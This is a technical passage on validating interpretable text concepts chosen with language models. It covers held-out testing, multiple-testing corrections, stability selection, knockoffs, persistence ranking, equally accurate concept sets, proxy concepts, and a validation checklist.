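Cross-validating an L1 penalty doesn't prevent the model from selecting variables unrelated to the outcome. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) took data on 4,088 genes from 115 bacterial samples and shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes had no link to the outcome. The model chosen by cross-validation still included 14 of them.

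### Splitting the texts

The simplest remedy is to select concepts on one part of the texts and test them on the rest. The held-out texts had no influence on the selection, so p-values computed on them are valid. If the language model's prompts include labeled texts, the split must come before the model proposes any concepts. BC-LLM, for example, proposes concepts from one half and uses the other half to accept or reject them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids the problem at the proposal stage by using a concept generator trained on an outside corpus, and then formally tests the many concepts the generator produces.

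Any of 20 tested concepts can still pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%. A less strict correction, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the accepted concepts. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most qi/m, where m is the number of tests and q the allowed rate, and accepts the i concepts with the smallest p-values. With 20 tests and a rate of 10%, the tenth smallest p-value can be as high as 0.05.

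Splitting the data isn't always necessary. With 400 texts, one could select 20 concepts on half of them and test those concepts on the other half, where a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to pass. Or one could test all 300 candidates on all 400 texts and divide the significance threshold by 300 instead of 20, which lowers the required correlation to about 0.19. Testing all the candidates this way works only if they were fixed without using these labels and the question is whether each concept predicts the label by itself. A split is better for testing whether a concept improves prediction beyond the other concepts, because a regression on 300 columns and 400 texts gives very imprecise weights.

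Rare concepts need a large test set. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of language-model features, the 12 features that first looked most selective responded mainly to word pieces that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text. The study now requires at least 60 occurrences before it scores a candidate. For common concepts, the number of texts needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the 0.0025 significance level requires about 1,500 held-out texts.

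### How HypotheSAEs validates its concepts

Movva and colleagues keep their test texts separate from the start. They set aside 4,400 of about 14,000 headline pairs for the final test to make small effects easier to detect.

The test then has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads each held-out text and decides whether each of the 20 named concepts applies.
2. A single regression predicts the label from all 20 columns of answers.
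3. A concept counts as confirmed if its weight has a p-value below 0.0025.

The test scores each concept's name, not the unnamed column used to select it, so a column can fail because it is badly named. Of the 60 concepts, 45 passed this test.

They also checked whether the concepts added anything to earlier findings. They generated 100 concepts for speeches in Congress, and 33 were significant. Of those 33, 28 stayed significant when the regression also included counts of 300 partisan phrases from a previous study. Adding the 33 concepts to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74.

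A significant weight can still be hard to interpret. In the Congress data, the concept "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed the test, although the share of Republican speakers differed by only one percentage point between speeches with and without it. Its weight depends on the other concepts in the regression, as does the weight of "is long and detailed" in the running example. Held-out tests also don't rule out information leakage, so the random-concept baseline is still needed.

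### Stability selection

A held-out test shows whether the chosen concepts predict the label, but not whether the rule would choose them again. Stability selection addresses the second question by repeating the selection many times:

1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Run the selection rule on that half and record the q concepts it picks, for instance the first q on the L1 path.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
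4. Keep each concept that the rule picked in at least a share π of the runs.

This takes little extra computing, because every run reuses the same concept matrix. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that values of π between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results. They also prove a limit on the expected number of useless concepts, V, that survive:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidates. With 300 candidates, 20 picks per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 300), or about 1.7 false selections. The table shows how it changes with q and π:

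| Concepts picked per run | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

The proof splits the texts into two non-overlapping halves. If the rule picks a useless concept from one half with probability at most q/p, it picks that concept from both halves with probability at most (q/p)², or 0.44% when it picks 20 out of 300. A concept that is picked in 90% of all runs must be picked from both halves in at least 80% of these splits. The chance of this for a useless concept is at most 0.44% / 0.8, or 0.56%, so the expected number of useless concepts selected from the 300 is at most about 1.7.

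The limit on q/p comes from two assumptions. The rule must pick useless concepts no more often than random guessing would, and the useless concepts must be exchangeable, which roughly means that the rule is equally likely to pick any of them. The second assumption is doubtful for concepts from a language model, because a useless concept that overlaps with a useful one gets picked much more often than one about an unrelated subject. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls this assumption restrictive but says it seems far from necessary in practice. Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth drop both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). Their version limits the number of surviving concepts that the rule rarely picks from a random half of the data, whether or not those concepts are useless.

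*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include all the real signals, but the limit on false selections grows with q².

### Split votes and stable mistakes

Near-duplicates can make a reliable finding look unstable. In 500 texts whose correlations match the running example, forward selection picks "praises the food" (A) first in about 88% of random halves and "calls the food delicious" (B) first in the other 12%. Neither reaches a threshold of 0.9, although a concept about praise for the food comes first every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest instead counting how often the rule picks at least one member of a related set. The clusters from deduplication can serve as these sets.

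Clusters don't fix every split vote. With a budget of two, "describes friendly staff" (C) is the second pick in roughly 60% of the halves and "lists several faults" (D) in the other 40%. These are different ideas that are almost equally useful, but the budget has room for only one. Allowing three picks per run would fix this.

The opposite error is keeping a concept that appears in every run but isn't needed, like the compound "slow or rude service" in the earlier example. With enough texts, L1 selects it alongside the two simple complaints in every half, so it gets a perfect stability score.

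Meinshausen and Bühlmann address such cases with the randomized lasso, which also changes each concept's penalty at random in every run. Suppose each penalty has a 50% chance of being multiplied by 2.5. At a low overall penalty, both simple complaints enter in every run. The compound stays out if its own penalty is high and the penalty on at least one of the simple complaints is low, which happens in three out of eight runs. It appears in only 62.5% of runs, below a threshold of 90%. In the gene data, this method ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one, while ordinary stability selection ranked only four of them that high.

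Resampling the texts doesn't test whether the candidate pool is stable. A second pool from the same prompts will contain different wordings and perhaps different ideas. Testing the whole procedure requires generating a new pool, repeating the selection and comparing the two lists of selected concepts by meaning.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test each concept by comparing it with an artificial copy. The copy has the same correlations with all the other columns as the original, but it has no link to the label beyond what the real columns already explain. A shuffled copy would be too weak a comparison, because shuffling also destroys the column's correlations with the other concepts. B would easily outperform a shuffled copy of itself, even though it adds almost nothing once A is in the model.

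The procedure fits one L1 model on all originals and copies together and computes, for each concept j,

Wⱼ = |weight of the concept| − |weight of its copy|

A useless concept is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method keeps concepts with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

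(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the allowed false discovery rate. If 40 concepts pass a threshold and three fall below the negative of that threshold, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a rate of 10%. Because of the added 1, the method returns either at least ten concepts or none at a rate of 10%, and a list of five requires a rate of at least 20%.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

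A feature can go unselected because its signal is weak or because another feature duplicates it, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't necessarily follow. The 10% rate is an average over repeated experiments, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. The guarantee requires a correct model of how the columns vary together, but the study used a normal distribution even though some features were zero for about 95% of the sentences. It reports results for one random seed and accuracy only on the training texts (77.4%), so it doesn't show whether the selection would hold up on new texts.

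Paraphrases in the pool also make the copies too similar to their originals. In this study's construction, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix limits how much any copy can differ from its original. That eigenvalue is 0.08 in the running example, so every copy would correlate with its original at 0.84. With exact duplicates in the pool, the copies would be practically identical to the originals and no concept could beat its copy by much, so deduplication should come first. Copies of yes/no columns should also contain yes/no answers, which a normal distribution doesn't produce.

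### Ranking by persistence

L1 weights can change a lot with the number of candidates. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check for this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They rank autoencoder features by the difference in average activation between two classes and fit separate L1 models on the top 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. They then rank the features in each model by absolute weight, and a feature's final score is its median rank across the models.

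The running example shows why one fit can mislead. The table gives each concept's rank by weight at a penalty of 0.10, with the pool growing in order of correlation with the rating:

| Candidates in the model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Top 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | – |
| All 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

D moves from third to first place when "is long and detailed" (E) is added to the pool. The median rank favors A, which does well in every model, and puts B last, but it doesn't show that D and E depend on each other. D's median would worsen to 3 if its absence from the smallest model counted as last place, so the method's description should state how missing ranks are handled.

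All the models use the same texts, so persistence doesn't measure how much the ranking would change with a new sample. It could complement stability selection but not replace it. Feldman and colleagues also chose their final features by hand from the persistent ones, looking for descriptions that suited the research question.

### Different concepts, equal accuracy

The selected concepts will unavoidably vary somewhat between samples because many sets of concepts are equally accurate. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. If each concept in a list of ten has two paraphrases that work as well as the original, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equivalent lists.

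The sets may also differ in meaning. In the running example, A and C together give an R² of 0.313, and A and D give 0.308. We would need about 40,000 held-out texts for that difference to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, we can't tell from the data whether friendly staff or a list of faults belongs in the model.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted equally accurate sets of text concepts, but Movva and colleagues report two sets that are almost equally accurate on Yelp. 20 concepts from HypotheSAEs had an R² of 0.755, and 20 from HypoGeniC, a method that prompts a language model with labeled examples, had 0.775. Both sets include plans to return and complaints about staff. Among the significant concepts, food poisoning and dishonest business practices appear only in the HypotheSAEs set, while a pleasant atmosphere and long waits appear only in the HypoGeniC set, so a restaurant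 owner would take different advice from each.

HypoGeniC's set is less informative than the other, however. It includes "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which has an R² of 0.67 by itself and nearly restates the rating. When two sets are about equally accurate, it makes sense to prefer the one with clearer and more specific concepts, and to tell readers that the other exists.

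### What a concept stands for

A stable, predictive concept can still be misleading. In the Congress data of Movva and colleagues, the concept most strongly associated with Republican speakers is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers. The majority party makes many of the routine procedural requests, so the phrase probably indicates that a speaker was in the majority. Testing the concept on speeches from a later Congress with a Democratic majority could reveal this. Held-out speeches from the same Congress can't, because Republicans are the majority in those too.

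If one suspects a particular substitute, one can score it and add it to the model. In the earlier wine-list example, suppose the concept's correlation with the rating is 0.20, the restaurant's price level has a correlation of 0.30 with the rating, and the concept and price level have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Price alone gives an R² of 0.090, and adding the wine list raises it by only 0.0006, so the wine list is just a sign of an expensive restaurant. This test works only if the substitute is measured well. If both columns hold yes/no answers, half the answers in each are yes, and 10% of the price answers are wrong, the wine list appears to add 0.009, about 15 times as much. When the substitute is known before selection, the methods of Xu and colleagues can adjust for it from the start.

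The fit between a name and its scores needs a separate check. Movva and colleagues prove a useful limit for labels between 0 and 1. Let the separation of a yes/no column be the difference in the average label between texts with a yes and texts with a no. The separation of the scores and that of the named concept can then differ by at most

(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share without the concept, share scored no)

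Precision is the share of the yes scores that are right, and recall is the share of texts with the concept that get a yes. If both are 0.9 and 80% of the texts lack the concept, the limit is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the scores have a separation of 0.30, the concept itself then has a separation of at least 0.175. If precision and recall are only 0.7, the limit is 0.375, which is larger than 0.30, so the concept itself may have no separation.

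None of these tests shows what would happen if someone changed the text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines the equivalent problem inside language models. When the researchers switched off single features, predictions based on correlations got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure its response to small changes. Guo and colleagues point out that error control, including knockoffs, doesn't test the effects of such changes. The weights in a concept bottleneck model show exactly how a changed score affects the prediction, but not whether a restaurant that hires friendlier staff will get better ratings.

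### A checklist for the final concepts

1. **Overlap across resamples.** Repeat the whole selection on 100 random halves of the texts. Report how often each concept appears and how often each cluster does. To compare two lists, divide the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts in both. Two lists of ten that share six score 6/14, or 0.43, while two random lists from a pool of 300 would usually share none.
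2. **Held-out accuracy after refitting.** Refit the selected concepts on the selection texts, without the L1 penalty, and measure accuracy on texts that played no part in proposing or choosing them. Test each concept's contribution on the held-out texts with a correction for multiple tests.
3. **Substitution by near-equivalents.** Replace each concept in turn with its closest paraphrases, with other concepts whose scores correlate strongly with it, and with any suspected substitute. Refit each time. If held-out accuracy stays within one standard error, list the alternative next to the original.
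4. **A second annotator model.** Have a language model from another developer score the held-out texts, keep the classifier's weights unchanged, and compare both the answers and the accuracy. For ten concepts and 2,000 texts, this takes 20,000 judgments. Low agreement on a concept suggests unclear wording or a scoring problem. High agreement is weaker evidence, since two models can share the same mistake, so it doesn't replace a comparison with human answers.
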